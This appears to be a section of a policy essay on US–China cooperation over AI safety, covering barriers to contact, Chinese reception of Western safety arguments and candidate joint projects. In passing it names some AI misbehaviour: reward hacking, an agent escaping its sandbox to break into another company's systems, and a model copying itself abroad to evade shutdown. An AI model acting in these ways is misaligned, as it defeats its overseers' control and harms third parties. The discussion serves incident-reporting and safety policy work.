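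The broad meaning of *anquan* raises a different worry, that a joint "safety" project could improve censorship. A cost model that penalizes calls for peaceful protest works in the same way as one that penalizes bomb-making instructions. Partners could avoid contributing directly to censorship by agreeing on the test questions in advance. The Singapore text shows that this is possible, since its policy areas include cyberattacks, biological weapons and child abuse, but not political speech. An agreed list wouldn't stop anyone from reusing the published method for censorship, though that is already possible without cooperation.

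Chinese officials and commentators are also suspicious of the word "safety". Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. According to Lee, they also called American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook". American supporters of a slowdown can reply that it would restrict their own companies too, but this is unlikely to satisfy a country trying to catch up, because a slowdown would also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

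### Barriers to contact

Researchers who want to cooperate may have trouble meeting. In 2020, the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions it associated with China's military. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City that year, partly because of visa problems. Meetings in third countries, such as those Singapore has hosted, avoid some of these obstacles, but they don't help researchers whose employers won't let them travel.

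American trade restrictions also discourage contact. In March 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to listed foreign organizations. The listing doesn't forbid noncommercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage such contact because the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. American export rules generally don't cover published research, so open papers and datasets are safer to exchange than private code or unpublished results.

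Some experts think a U.S.-China AI safety dialogue requires the United States to maintain or tighten its controls on chip exports, while others think it requires loosening them, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Semafor found a similar divide over whether to talk at all. Those who favored talks were still wary of trusting China, and others feared that talks could backfire.

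### Does Western safety advocacy work in China?

In a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs argued that "the Western AI safety playbook" doesn't transfer to China. In the November follow-up, he wrote that Chinese companies seemed to him to be starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond human ability. If he is right, warnings about superintelligence would seem remote even to people who are building very capable systems.

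Confidence in the government's power may also make warnings about AI safety less persuasive. Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could respond to an uncontrollable AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. That might work against a system confined to Chinese data centers, but it would do much less against one that had copied itself abroad or against a person using a downloaded model to plan an attack.

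Other explanations are cultural. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) describes a greater concern with shame and "face", deeper cynicism about people's motives, and a nationalism based on past humiliation by foreign powers. These are the impressions of a Chinese-American who left China at age four, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as evidence about Chinese researchers.

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that AI safety has to become a domestic priority in China and can't succeed as a foreign demand. He compares it to climate change, which Chinese policymakers began taking seriously around the late 2000s. The comparison has limits. Cutting emissions also helped China rely less on imported oil and gas and build a large clean-technology industry, but it is less clear what China would gain economically from preventing a loss of control over AI.

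Western arguments do reach Chinese readers, however. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* gives several examples. A financial news service published a nearly complete translation of "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but left out a paragraph that called the Chinese Communist Party a threat. An abridged version of "AI 2027", an American forecast, omitted everything about China. Both versions kept the technical warnings.

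This suggests that the playbook fails mainly where it combines a technical risk with a political judgment about China. Technical research avoids much of this problem because a Chinese reader can accept that a reward model scores long answers too highly, or that fine-tuning can undo safety training, without accepting any claim about who should lead in AI.

### Cooperation that the evidence favors

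In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, researchers at Oxford looked for subjects on which the two countries' views already overlap. The record of Chinese alignment research can also be used to check whether both countries already have people working on a subject, and several proposals meet both criteria.

The most urgent task is to agree on a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues recommend one, along with rules for what countries should report and to whom, and Casper and Mindermann call for shared incident reporting. The American and Chinese governments need such a definition to make their new channel work. Reward hacking provides useful borderline cases. An agent that copies a published bug fix during training probably isn't an international incident, but an agent that leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company's system might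 be. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also urge the two governments to start talking regularly before they face an emergency.

Safety for downloadable models is another good candidate for cooperation, since Chinese companies have released many of the strongest ones. In a discussion hosted by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, speakers from Tongji University, Fudan and Alibaba considered frontier model safety and open-source governance as areas for cooperation. The Singapore text includes a call for safeguards that survive further training, the problem Peking University researchers studied in their work on elasticity. American and Chinese researchers could test the same safeguards on the same open models and publish the results without exchanging anything secret.

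The subject is also politically awkward because anyone can download an open model, and Bessent has said he wants the talks to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors, according to Semafor. Researchers can measure how well a model's safeguards hold up, but it is up to governments to decide whether companies should release a model whose safeguards fail.

Benchmarks in several languages would be easier to agree on. Bucknall and colleagues expect international cooperation to be especially useful here, because testing a model well takes knowledge of the local language and culture. Casper and Mindermann also want safety tests that cover many languages. Chinese groups could draw on their experience with CValues and Flames, and Western groups could add questions in other languages. Similar benchmarks could use pairs of answers to test whether a reward model's preferences change with the language.

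Bucknall and colleagues and the Venice meeting both strongly support verification, but it has less to do with what Chinese alignment groups study, because much of it involves hardware, cryptography and records of computing use. Reward modeling would help only indirectly, for instance if a company wanted to prove that it had trained a model on a particular safety dataset.

Joint testing of unreleased models is the hardest proposal to carry out. In 2026, even Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, only came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An American and a Chinese company would have the same commercial worries and also have to deal with export controls and two suspicious governments.
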